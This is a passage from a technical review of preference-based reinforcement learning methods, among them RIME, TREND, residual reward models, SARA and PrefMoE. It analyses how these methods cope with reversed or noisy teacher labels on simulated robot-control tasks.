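1. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ).
2. If the teacher reverses such a label, the model gives the reversed version a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ).
3. The divergence of a reversed label is therefore at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is approximately −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small.

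RIME's base threshold is −ln ρ + αρ, with α = 0.5. With ρ = 0.3, the model gives correct labels a probability of at least 0.74 and reversed labels at most 0.26. The base threshold is 1.20 + 0.15 = 1.35, so RIME rejects labels with a predicted probability below 0.26.

RIME cannot measure ρ because it has no record of which labels are correct. Instead, it uses the largest divergence among the labels it trained on in the previous round, and it starts with ρ at infinity so that every label passes in the first round. The filter is lenient early on because of the approximation in step 3. At ρ = 10, the approximate threshold is 2.7, while the exact threshold is 0.00005 and would reject almost every label.

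The base threshold would also reject many correct labels whenever the agent learns something new, because the reward model predicts poorly on unfamiliar behaviour. Labels for this behaviour make the divergences more spread out, so RIME adds a multiple of their standard deviation to the threshold. The multiple starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1.

RIME reverses labels above a second, fixed threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, and trains on the reversed labels. At that level, the model gives the stated label a probability of less than 0.001. With segments of 50 steps, an average difference of 0.14 per step in learned reward between the two segments is enough to exceed the threshold.

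The table applies these rules with ρ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a lower threshold of 2.85 early in training and 1.85 later.

| Model's probability for the stated label | Divergence | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | Keep | Set aside |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | Set aside | Set aside |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverse | Reverse |

RIME keeps the labels it rejects and rechecks all stored labels whenever it updates the reward model, so it can later accept a label it had rejected.

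The lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker-walk and 0.71 on Button Press. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49, so by the end of training on Button Press, RIME was using almost only labels that agreed with the reward model's ranking. If that ranking was wrong somewhere, RIME set aside the labels that could have corrected it. Cheng and colleagues recognise that such selection errors accumulate and respond by giving the reward model a better initialisation.

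### The warm start

When the queries begin, PEBBLE keeps the policy from its exploration phase but resets the critic and replaces the exploration reward with the output of an untrained reward model. Cheng and colleagues observed that performance then drops sharply, which is easy to see when 30% of labels are wrong. They also prove that reward errors can accumulate in the critic, where an average error of δ per step in the learned reward can produce an average error of up to δ / (1 − γ), or 100δ with the discount factor of 0.99.

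During the exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. It also keeps the critic, so the policy, critic and reward model are consistent with one another when the queries begin, and training on labels then gradually changes all three. This warm start makes the switch smoother, but it does not help the filter identify correct labels, because the exploration reward is for reaching unfamiliar states rather than for performing a task such as walking.

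### Results at five error rates

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on all six tasks at five error rates between 10% and 30%, with ten runs in each condition. They compared it with PEBBLE and with three methods that modify PEBBLE to learn from fewer labels:

- SURF trains on shortened copies of labelled segments, and on unlabelled pairs for which the reward model is already very confident of the answer.
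- RUNE rewards the agent for visiting states on which several reward models disagree.
- MRN periodically adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic trained on it agrees with the teacher's labels.

All five methods picked queries by disagreement. The table gives the average return for the first three tasks and the average success rate for the others, across all five error rates.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
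|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 838 | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 |
| Cheetah-run | 602 | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 |
| Quadruped-walk | 416 | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 |
| Button Press | 86% | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% |
| Sweep Into | 52% | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Hammer | 42% | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% |

RIME came first on five tasks and tied with PEBBLE on Cheetah. These results made it the state of the art in 2024 for uniformly reversed labels on these tasks. Its win on Hammer is the least certain, with standard deviations of 42 percentage points for RIME and 32 for PEBBLE.

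RIME's advantage over PEBBLE is mainly at high error rates, and averaging over all error rates hides this. On Button Press with 10% of labels reversed, PEBBLE succeeded in 93% of episodes and RIME in almost all. With 30% reversed, PEBBLE succeeded in 22% and RIME in 80%, even though Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the number of labels at error rates of 20% and above.

Some of RIME's advantage is unrelated to wrong labels. On Walker with an oracle teacher, RIME averaged 959 and PEBBLE averaged 877, so RIME led by 82 points before any labels were reversed. With errors, it led by 146 points. On Button Press, both methods succeeded every time with the oracle, so the gap of 36 percentage points between their averages with errors is a much cleaner measure of robustness.

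Cheng and colleagues also looked for the error rate at which RIME breaks down. On Walker with 1,000 labels, its return fell from 741 at 30% errors to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. At 50%, where labels contain no information, RIME scored 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000, so 1,000 labels at 45% were about as useful as none.

These numbers allow a rough check of the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule. By that rule, 1,000 labels at a 30% error rate are worth 160 correct ones, and 10,000 labels at 40% are worth 400. RIME should therefore have scored higher with the larger set, but it scored 555 with that set and 741 with the smaller one. A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs those predictions to be mostly right, and extra labels don't seem to make up for it when they aren't.

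### Which parts of RIME matter

Cheng and colleagues removed RIME's components in various combinations and ran each version five times on two tasks. In the table, "filter" means setting aside labels above the lower threshold.

| Version | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
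| Filter and reversal | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start and reversal | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and filter | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All three (RIME) | 909 | 741 | almost 100% | 80% |

On Walker, filtering and reversal helped little without the warm start and scored below PEBBLE at a 10% error rate. Walker runs use few labels, so the reward model has trained on very little data when filtering begins. On Button Press, which uses many times more labels, filtering and reversal without the warm start achieved three times PEBBLE's success rate at a 30% error rate.

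The effect of reversing labels is harder to explain. Cheng and colleagues write that it always brought some improvement, but adding it to the warm start lowered the Button Press success rate from 93% to 90% at a 10% error rate. They suggest that reversal makes the model more confident and recovers labels that would otherwise be wasted. Yet when RIME reverses a label, the model already gives the new label a probability above 0.999, so the loss gradient at the model's output is below 0.001. The new label might still help later by keeping the model from drifting away from that answer. On Button Press at a 30% error rate, adding reversal to the other two components raised the success rate from 51% to 80%, but with five runs per version, that difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

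*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on preference learning for language models, gives another reason for caution about reversing labels. In one of its simulations, one setting reversed between 27% and 85% of the wrong labels, depending on how clear-cut they were, and removed at most 0.05% of the correct comparisons. That setting still estimated the underlying preferences no more accurately than another that was less suited to correcting labels.

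The moving threshold has better support. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with fixed values from 0.5 to 1.3 at an error rate of 30%. The best fixed value scored 468 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, compared with 741 and 80% for the moving threshold. A fixed value of 0.5 scored 98 on Walker. At the start of training, the model gives each label a probability of about 0.5, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects nearly every label and leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

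Cheng and colleagues examined RIME's settings on Walker with 30% of labels reversed, one of the conditions in the main comparison, and found the method sensitive to the size of the allowance for spread. Someone training a robot from human labels has no ground-truth return to use for tuning this allowance.

### Standard remedies for noisy labels

Predicting a teacher's choice is an ordinary classification problem, so Cheng and colleagues could add four existing remedies for wrong labels to PEBBLE and compare them with RIME:

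- Adaptive denoising training (ADT) drops the labels with the largest losses. The share it drops rises gradually to 30%.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) replaces the loss −ln P with 1 − P.
- t-CE keeps the first few terms of the series −ln P = (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + … . With four terms, the loss on a single label can't exceed 2.08.
- Label smoothing uses the same 0.95 and 0.05 as B-Pref's test of it.

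MAE has a theoretical advantage under uniform noise. Its losses for the two possible labels, 1 − P and P, always add up to 1. Reversing labels with probability ε therefore turns an average loss of L into ε + (1 − 2ε) · L, which is lowest for the same model as before. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a constant sum is necessary and sufficient for a strong form of robustness to uniform noise, whatever class of models the learner uses. MAE would thus avoid the failure in the distance-and-height example, at least if training found the model with the lowest loss.

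The next table gives the results at an error rate of 30%. Its second column gives the pull of a reversed label when the model correctly scores the two segments at 5 and 1.

| Method | Pull of a reversed label | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.98 | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 0.93 | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| t-CE | 0.07 | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
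| MAE | 0.02 | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| ADT | 0 if dropped | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 0 if set aside | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The methods that greatly reduce the pull of improbable labels mostly did better than PEBBLE. Label smoothing, which hardly reduces it, didn't help. The label smoothing result extends B-Pref's negative result from one task to four and from 10% errors to 30%. MAE also reduces the pull of correct labels that contradict the model to only 0.02, so the model is slow to learn from its mistakes. That may be why MAE helped so much on Button Press, where labels are plentiful, and so little on Walker.

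RIME had the highest average on all four tasks, though its lead over ADT on Quadruped was negligible. ADT had the advantage that its maximum share of dropped labels matched the true error rate, which RIME doesn't need, but it ran without a warm start. Without a warm start, RIME scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press at this error rate, below ADT's 572 and 74%. The variation between runs is too large to call ADT the better filter, but the comparison gives no evidence that RIME's filter is better than dropping the worst 30% of labels. Testing ADT with a warm start would have settled which filter is better.

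Cheng and colleagues didn't test the corrected loss or the adjustment Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The corrected loss did better than both ordinary training and label smoothing in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments with language models, but it is unknown whether it would work with 1,000 labels and a changing agent.

### Does label efficiency make a method fragile?

SURF, RUNE and MRN all aim to learn more from each label, and all three scored below PEBBLE on every task in the main comparison. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes methods rely too heavily on label quality. This is plausible because SURF's reward model, having learned from wrong labels, may confidently mislabel further pairs, and MRN uses the teacher's labels a second time to judge the critic.

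Testing the claim also requires scores with correct labels. Cheng and colleagues ran MRN, PEBBLE and RIME with an oracle teacher on four tasks, five times each. The table shows those scores, then the averages with 10% to 30% of labels reversed.

| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 877 → 692 | 914 → 537 | 959 → 838 |
| Quadruped-walk | 620 → 209 | 683 → 140 | 678 → 416 |
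| Button Press | 100% → 50% | 100% → 43% | 100% → 86% |
| Hammer | 37% → 26% | 67% → 6% | 56% → 42% |

MRN's results fit the claim, since it matched or beat PEBBLE on all four tasks with correct labels but fell below it on all four with wrong ones. The reversal is largest on Hammer, although both methods' oracle scores there vary by about 40 percentage points from run to run. This comparison has no oracle scores for SURF and RUNE, so their low averages could reflect fragility or a poor fit to these tasks and settings.

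RIME's results are evidence against a general conflict between efficiency and robustness. With correct labels, it scored higher than MRN on Walker and about the same on Quadruped, and its score fell much less than MRN's when the labels were wrong.

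## TREND and residual reward models: demonstrations and prior rewards

RIME sorts correct labels from wrong ones using only the labels and its own predictions. Two methods from 2025 also use other information. TREND uses a few recordings of an expert completing the task, and a residual reward model starts from a reward function that was written or learned beforehand. Both do better than PEBBLE when labels are wrong, but finding out why requires extra runs.

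Suppose a method trained with three demonstrations succeeds in 80% of episodes when 40% of labels are reversed, and outperforms a baseline trained without demonstrations. The method may be robust to the wrong labels, or it may have learned from the demonstrations and made little use of the labels. One control is to give the baseline the same three demonstrations. If the method still performs better, the demonstrations alone don't explain its lead. Another control is to train the method with its demonstrations but no preference labels. If it still succeeds in 80% of episodes, the labels contributed nothing and their error rate doesn't matter.

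### How TREND selects labels

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, build on PEBBLE. PEBBLE and RIME can also train three reward models, but RIME averages their predictions and judges each label by that average. TREND's three models judge the labels separately. For each batch:

1. Each model computes its cross-entropy loss on every label.
2. It selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses.
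3. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each model trains only on the labels it receives.

A model that selects its own training labels tends to repeat its mistakes, because a wrong label it has started to fit has a small loss. The other models start from different weights and see the labels in a different order, so they are less likely to have made the same mistake. Huang and colleagues tested this on Hammer with 40% of labels reversed. Models that trained on their own selections did worse than models that exchanged them, but better than PEBBLE.

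In the same condition, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them correct, the filter therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones. This cut the error rate from 40% to 20% but also discarded about 12 correct labels.

The 60% is fixed in advance and equals the share of correct labels at the highest error rate in the experiments. At a 20% error rate, it discards at least 20 correct labels out of every 100. Huang and colleagues tried values from 50% to 65% on Hammer at a 40% error rate and found that performance could fall when the value was too high or too low. They recommend matching it to the estimated share of correct labels, which someone working with human teachers would have to guess.

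### What the demonstrations add

TREND replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the expert's actions. Cloning then continues alongside reinforcement learning. The share of each training batch that comes from the demonstrations falls from half to a quarter over 50,000 steps. The policy's loss is the usual SAC loss plus four times the squared difference between its actions and the expert's. The second term doesn't use preference labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it.

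Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per condition. They gave it one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. At the 40% error rate, it succeeded in more than 80% of episodes on all three tasks.

The first control gave PEBBLE and RIME the same number of demonstrations as TREND, added in the same way. With 40% of labels wrong, TREND still led these baselines by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. This is good evidence that its label selection matters.

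The comparison may still be unfair to RIME. TREND replaces the exploration phase with cloning. If Huang and colleagues did the same with RIME, they removed its warm start, which had raised its scores in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

In a test of TREND's separate components on Button Press with 40% label errors, PEBBLE failed completely and TREND's label selection alone reached about 40% success. Adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%. With the same demonstration, PEBBLE no longer failed completely but stayed well below TREND. The test didn't include RIME, and Huang and colleagues don't state how many labels each run used, so it remains open whether TREND's filter is better than RIME's when neither has demonstrations.

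The second control was a policy trained by behaviour cloning alone, and TREND outperformed it everywhere. But this policy had neither preference labels nor practice in the simulator. With one to three demonstrations and randomised starting positions, a cloned policy soon reaches situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A more demanding control would let the agent practise in the simulator with a reward learned from the demonstrations alone.

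An experiment with a vision-language model as the teacher gives some evidence on whether demonstrations alone could explain TREND's success. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, compared images of the two segments. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, and TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains on such labels without filtering them, succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration. (TREND usually uses two demonstrations on this task, so it may have had one more.) On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. If demonstrations alone were enough, labels this poor should have mattered less. But a reward model trained on them can also pull the policy away from what it learned by cloning, so this experiment isn't equivalent to a run without labels.

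### Correcting a prior reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, put the extra information into the reward. Their reward model is a sum:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The prior reward, r₀, stays fixed during training. The residual, r′, is a neural network that learns from preference labels and takes the prior's value as one of its inputs. The residual therefore only has to learn where the prior ranks segments wrongly. If the prior scores segment A 2 points higher than segment B and the residual is still close to zero, the model gives A a 0.88 probability of being preferred. *CoRe* (2026) likewise combines a hand-designed reward with a learned residual, using feedback from vision-language models.

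Cao and colleagues tried four priors on Meta-World. The first is the negative distance from the object to its target, the second is the negative distance from the gripper to the object, and the third is their sum. The fourth is a reward learned from 50 demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function so that the agent's behaviour comes to resemble the expert's.

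The two distances overlap with what the scripted teacher uses to answer queries. Meta-World's reward for Button Press has one term for bringing the gripper close to the button and another for moving the button to its target position. The combined prior therefore roughly approximates the hidden reward function, which PEBBLE has to learn entirely from labels.

The effect is largest when labels are scarce. The table gives success rates at the end of training, with correct labels and five runs per condition.

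| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | Object to target | Gripper to object | Both distances | Learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press, 5,000 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Button Press, 2,000 | 85% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 76% |
| Button Press, 1,000 | 59% | 84% | 96% | 97% | 46% |
| Sweep Into, 5,000 | 38% | 63% | 94% | 96% | 79% |

The gripper-to-object prior did almost as well as the prior that used both distances. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior helps most when it rewards the first stage of a task, because the arm has to reach the object before manipulating it. But on Button Press, the prior reward learned from demonstrations made the agent perform worse than PEBBLE at all three label budgets.

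### Stochastic and mistaken labels

Cao and colleagues then trained on Button Press with two of B-Pref's teachers, Stoc with β = 1 and Mistake with a 10% error rate. The success rates average over all of training, so they are lower than final scores would be.

| Reward model | Oracle | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 71% | 75% | 18% |
| Prior: object to target | 76% | 75% | 17% |
| Prior: gripper to object | 87% | 86% | 34% |
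| Prior: both distances | 88% | 86% | 33% |
| Prior: learned from demonstrations | 74% | 69% | 35% |

They describe residual models as performing well with stochastic labels. But PEBBLE, which has no protection against label errors, also scored no lower with Stoc than with the oracle. This is likely because Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. In this version of Meta-World, the Button Press reward goes up to 10 per step and the segments have 50 steps, so even a 2% difference in reward makes Stoc's errors very rare. Stoc was therefore probably a very mild test, except early in training.

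The Mistake setting was a severe one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method "still cannot fully address the issue of mistaken feedback", because the residual needs correct labels to adjust the prior. With both distances as the prior, the model's lead over PEBBLE was 17.5 percentage points with correct labels and 15 with mistaken ones, so the prior gave the agent a better start but didn't make it less sensitive to wrong labels. The prior learned from demonstrations may be an exception, since its lead grew from 4 points to 16. PEBBLE's 18% is puzzlingly low, given that Cheng and colleagues measured 93% for it on this task at the same error rate. Averaging over training explains only part of the gap.

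The prior offers so little protection because a residual model trains with the same cross-entropy loss as PEBBLE and has no filter. A reversed label therefore affects training as strongly as it would in PEBBLE whenever the model is equally sure of the correct answer. The residual can also outweigh the prior. Cao and colleagues showed this on Door Unlock by reversing the sign of the combined distance prior, so that it penalised progress. With correct labels, the residual overcame this prior and the agent still reached a 100% success rate, though it learned more slowly than PEBBLE. Wrong labels can presumably override a good prior in the same way.

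### Does the agent need the labels at all?

Cao and colleagues trained SAC on each prior alone, without any preference labels. On Door Unlock, these agents succeeded at most 60% of the time, while the residual models reached 100%, so the labels added information that the priors lacked.

On the other four tasks, including Button Press, they report that some priors, such as the two distances combined, were already enough for the agent to learn quickly. The 97% success rate with 1,000 labels may therefore show that the agent did not need most of the labels, rather than that it learned efficiently from so few.

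It also suggests a harder test for the experiment with mistaken labels, against SAC trained on the priors alone. If the combined distances are enough to learn Button Press, an agent that ignored the labels might have done much better than the 33% average of the agent that used them. Cao and colleagues' results with mistaken labels include PEBBLE, the four residual models and SAC trained on the true reward, but not SAC trained on the priors. A method that adds labels to side information should at least beat that information alone, and we don't know whether this one did at a 10% error rate.

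They also ran some comparisons where both sides had the same information. On Button Press, they took the reward network learned from 50 demonstrations and fine-tuned it directly on preference labels. The resulting agent succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 100% for the residual model, which used the same network as a fixed prior. Both agents had the same demonstrations, so the difference came from how each method used them.

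In experiments with camera images, the residual model with a prior learned from 100 demonstrations averaged 66% on Sweep Into, while PEBBLE averaged 2%. But the residual model also used an image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, trained on the same demonstrations. When Cao and colleagues gave the other methods this encoder, PEBBLE still did badly on Sweep Into, but residual models with simple hand-written priors overtook the one with the learned prior. Part of the learned-prior model's original advantage therefore came from the encoder.

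None of these comparisons with equal information used wrong labels. Cao and colleagues also didn't compare their method with RIME or any other filter, although the two approaches could be combined. A good prior would give a filter fairly reliable predictions from the first round, when RIME's predictions are weakest.

### R2N and irrelevant observations

The word "noise" can also refer to what the agent observes. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) present R2N ("Robust-to-Noise") and test it on DM Control tasks with up to 95% of the numbers in each observation random and irrelevant to the task. The teacher compares segments by the true reward, and they explicitly leave teachers' errors out of scope.

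R2N removes 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model. After every 100 updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the loss gradient is largest. This tends to keep connections to useful inputs and remove those to random numbers. The actor and critic use a similar procedure because they receive the same observations.

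On Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels, the returns over five runs were as follows.

| Share of random inputs | PEBBLE | R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

These percentages are not comparable to label error rates. A teacher who reversed 90% of labels would teach the agent to do the opposite of the task. When 90% of inputs are random, every label is still correct, but the relevant inputs are harder to find. More labels help little with this. With 90% random inputs, raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 labels increased PEBBLE's return only from 176 to 277.

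R2N might still help with wrong labels. When 90% of the inputs are random, the Cheetah's observation grows from 17 numbers to 171, which gives the network more ways to memorise a wrong label. Muslimani and colleagues didn't test whether R2N helps with this, so its scores can't be ranked against those of RIME or TREND.

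## Corrupted labels in fixed datasets: SARA, PrefMoE and reward-free pre-training

In the experiments so far, the agent collects its own data, and the labels influence what it does next. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning instead starts from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without rewards and a fixed set of labels comparing pairs of segments from that dataset. Usually a reward model learns from the labels and assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm then trains a policy on these rewards. The agent is run in the simulator only for the final test.

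Wrong labels affect offline learning differently from online learning. An online agent that learns a wrong reward produces more of the wrong behaviour, and the next queries come from that behaviour. Errors can therefore build up, but the teacher can also correct them. In a fixed dataset, wrong labels cannot change the recorded behaviour, and there are no later queries to correct them. Some parts of RIME also lose their purpose offline, because there is no exploration phase for a warm start and no unfamiliar behaviour arrives in later rounds.

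The recordings limit what the agent can learn. On Cheetah-run, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang et al.) reports a return of 250 with no added label errors, while RIME averaged 602 online with 10% to 30% of labels reversed. Yang et al.'s recordings came from agents that sought unfamiliar states without a task. With better recordings, an offline agent may do well even if its labels are useless.

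### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on recordings of the hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, from the widely used D4RL collection of offline datasets. They first replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The agents often did much better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward. The effect also appeared on Meta-World datasets and with several algorithms, including implicit Q-learning (IQL), which SARA and PrefMoE both use to train their policies.

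Offline algorithms cannot try actions that are missing from the recordings, so they are pessimistic and assume that those actions lead to bad outcomes. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the given rewards while staying within the states and actions in the data. If all the rewards are zero, only the constraint remains. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

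Whether it produces good behaviour depends on the recordings. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, but can continue indefinitely if it reaches the key. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore goes to the key, even if the rewards penalise doing so. If the data are biased against the task, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

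This complicates any test of robustness to wrong labels. Suppose a method scores 88 with correct labels and 86 with 40% of them reversed, and an agent trained on the true reward scores 90. If an agent trained on a constant reward scores 80, the labels' contribution has fallen from 8 points to 6, out of a possible 10. If the constant-reward agent scores 86, the corrupted labels have contributed nothing. A fairer measure of what the labels add is

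share of possible gain = (score − constant-reward score) / (true-reward score − constant-reward score).

If the denominator is close to zero or negative, the dataset is unsuitable for comparing reward models.

A random-reward baseline covers a different case from a constant reward. The outputs of a reward model trained on useless labels vary arbitrarily from state to state and can draw the policy towards arbitrary parts of the data, so the model may do worse than a constant reward. Li and colleagues drew a separate random reward for each step, and such rewards partly average out over similar states. Training a method's own reward model on labels chosen by coin toss would more closely match the effect of useless labels.

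Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one. Two papers on preference learning used different datasets instead. Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on DM Control because of the survival instinct in D4RL. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built a new offline dataset on which scores should reflect the quality of the learned rewards.

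LiRE, a method from Choi and colleagues, arranges segments in a ranked list. The teacher picks the better of two segments or declares a tie. If the list runs A, B, C, D, the reward model can learn that A's lead over D is larger than its lead over B, which separate comparisons do not reveal. Choi and colleagues report better results than with ordinary pairs, even with fewer labels. However, one wrong answer can misplace a segment relative to several others, so LiRE may be more sensitive to labelling errors than methods that treat each pair separately.

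### SARA: similarity to preferred examples

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, stop using the labels as comparisons. Their method, SARA, splits every pair and puts the winner in a preferred set and the loser in a non-preferred set. Tied segments go into both. Training then works as follows:

1. A first neural network turns each segment into a vector.
2. SARA randomly divides each set into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as one vector.
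3. Training moves the two preferred vectors closer together and away from the two non-preferred ones. SARA redraws the halves in every pass through the data.
4. After training, the networks summarise the whole preferred set as a single vector. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for the behaviour so far, a number between −1 and 1.

A reversed label puts one wrong segment in each set. At a 20% error rate, four fifths of each set is still correct, and the summary can reflect what most members have in common. But SARA discards the information about which segment each winner beat, so a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent segment that beat a good one.

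Rajaram and colleagues used human labels for D4RL datasets and reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that were not ties. These reversals came on top of any mistakes the labellers had already made. The main comparison covers four locomotion datasets and two in which a robot arm works in a kitchen, with eight runs per condition and only 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset. SARA's competitors were Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to whole segments, the same model with ADT (which drops the labels with the largest losses), and DPPO, which trains a policy from preferences without a reward model. Averaged over the six datasets, the scores are:

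| Labels reversed | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with ADT | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA's lead over Preference Transformer is about 1 point at the two lower error rates and about 10 points at the two higher ones, as expected of a robust method. Rajaram and colleagues report that its advantage over each competitor is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, although each dataset appears four times. Individual results also vary a lot. On one hopper dataset, DPPO scored 29 with 20% of labels reversed and 55 with 40% reversed.

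The experiment has no constant-reward or random-reward baseline, and IQL trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, less than SARA with 20% of its labels reversed. Rajaram and colleagues also measured the correlation between each method's learned rewards and the true rewards, and the results suggest why a baseline is needed. The results below are for a two-legged walker whose recordings include many by an expert policy. Training on the true reward scored 107.6 on this dataset.

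| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer: correlation | Score | SARA: correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.84 | 108.4 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 | 0.86 | 108.7 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 | 0.81 | 108.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 | 0.51 | 109.0 |

At a 20% error rate, Preference Transformer's rewards had almost no correlation with the true ones, yet its policy's score did not drop. Poorly correlated rewards can still be useful, because two quite different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. But the same result would also appear if a policy could score well just by staying close to the expert recordings. SARA's steady score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although its rewards stayed closer to the true ones than Preference Transformer's did.

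The mixed-quality datasets are more informative. Rajaram and colleagues replaced SARA's summaries of whole sets with vectors for individual segments, and its similarity reward with a Bradley-Terry reward model. With 20% of labels reversed, the score fell from 76 to 57 on the walker's mixed recordings but stayed at about 109 on the recordings with many expert runs. How SARA computes rewards clearly matters on the mixed data, but the test changed two parts of the method at once, so it is unclear which one protects against reversed labels.

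SARA has no published test on Meta-World, and its only use on DM Control is a small online demonstration without label errors. In that demonstration, Rajaram and colleagues added SARA's reward to the task reward, and a simulated two-joint arm learned to reach its target counterclockwise.

### PrefMoE: several reward models for conflicting labels

A label can contradict another without either being a slip, because people judge by different standards. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that a single reward model averages such standards into one that fits nobody. PrefMoE trains four reward networks, called experts, on top of shared layers that process the states and actions. A small network called the router looks at the whole segment and assigns each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the reward at each step is the weighted average of the experts' outputs:

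reward(t) = g₁ · r₁(t) + g₂ · r₂(t) + g₃ · r₃(t) + g₄ · r₄(t).

All parts learn together from the usual cross-entropy loss. An added penalty keeps the average weights equal across experts, because otherwise one expert soon gets most of the weight.

The router receives the segment but not who labelled it. If two people give opposite answers to the same query, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for both, so, like a single reward model, it can only predict something between the two answers. The experts can specialise in different kinds of behaviour, which helps only if people's standards vary with the behaviour they are watching.

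Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE with human labels on five Meta-World tasks and on D4RL, training every policy with IQL and running each condition five times. Their main comparison was PrefMMT, which is identical to PrefMoE with one expert. They also compared PrefMoE with a simple reward model and a version of RIME's filter adapted to fixed data, both of which score each step separately. They added reversed labels only on D4RL locomotion.

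| Reward model | Meta-World success rate | D4RL locomotion | D4RL locomotion, 30% more labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 62.7% | 60.7 | – |
| Adapted RIME | 62.5% | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| PrefMMT | 73.4% | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| PrefMoE | 74.6% | 84.3 | about 74 |

On Meta-World, the extra experts made little difference. PrefMoE led PrefMMT by 6 percentage points on Sweep Into and trailed it by 6 on Door Open. Only ten people labelled the Meta-World data, compared with 100 for D4RL. On D4RL locomotion, the two methods performed almost equally when Yuan and colleagues used labels from ten people, and PrefMoE's lead grew as they added labels from more people. This trend supports their explanation better than the overall scores do, since higher overall scores could also come from four experts having more parameters than one.

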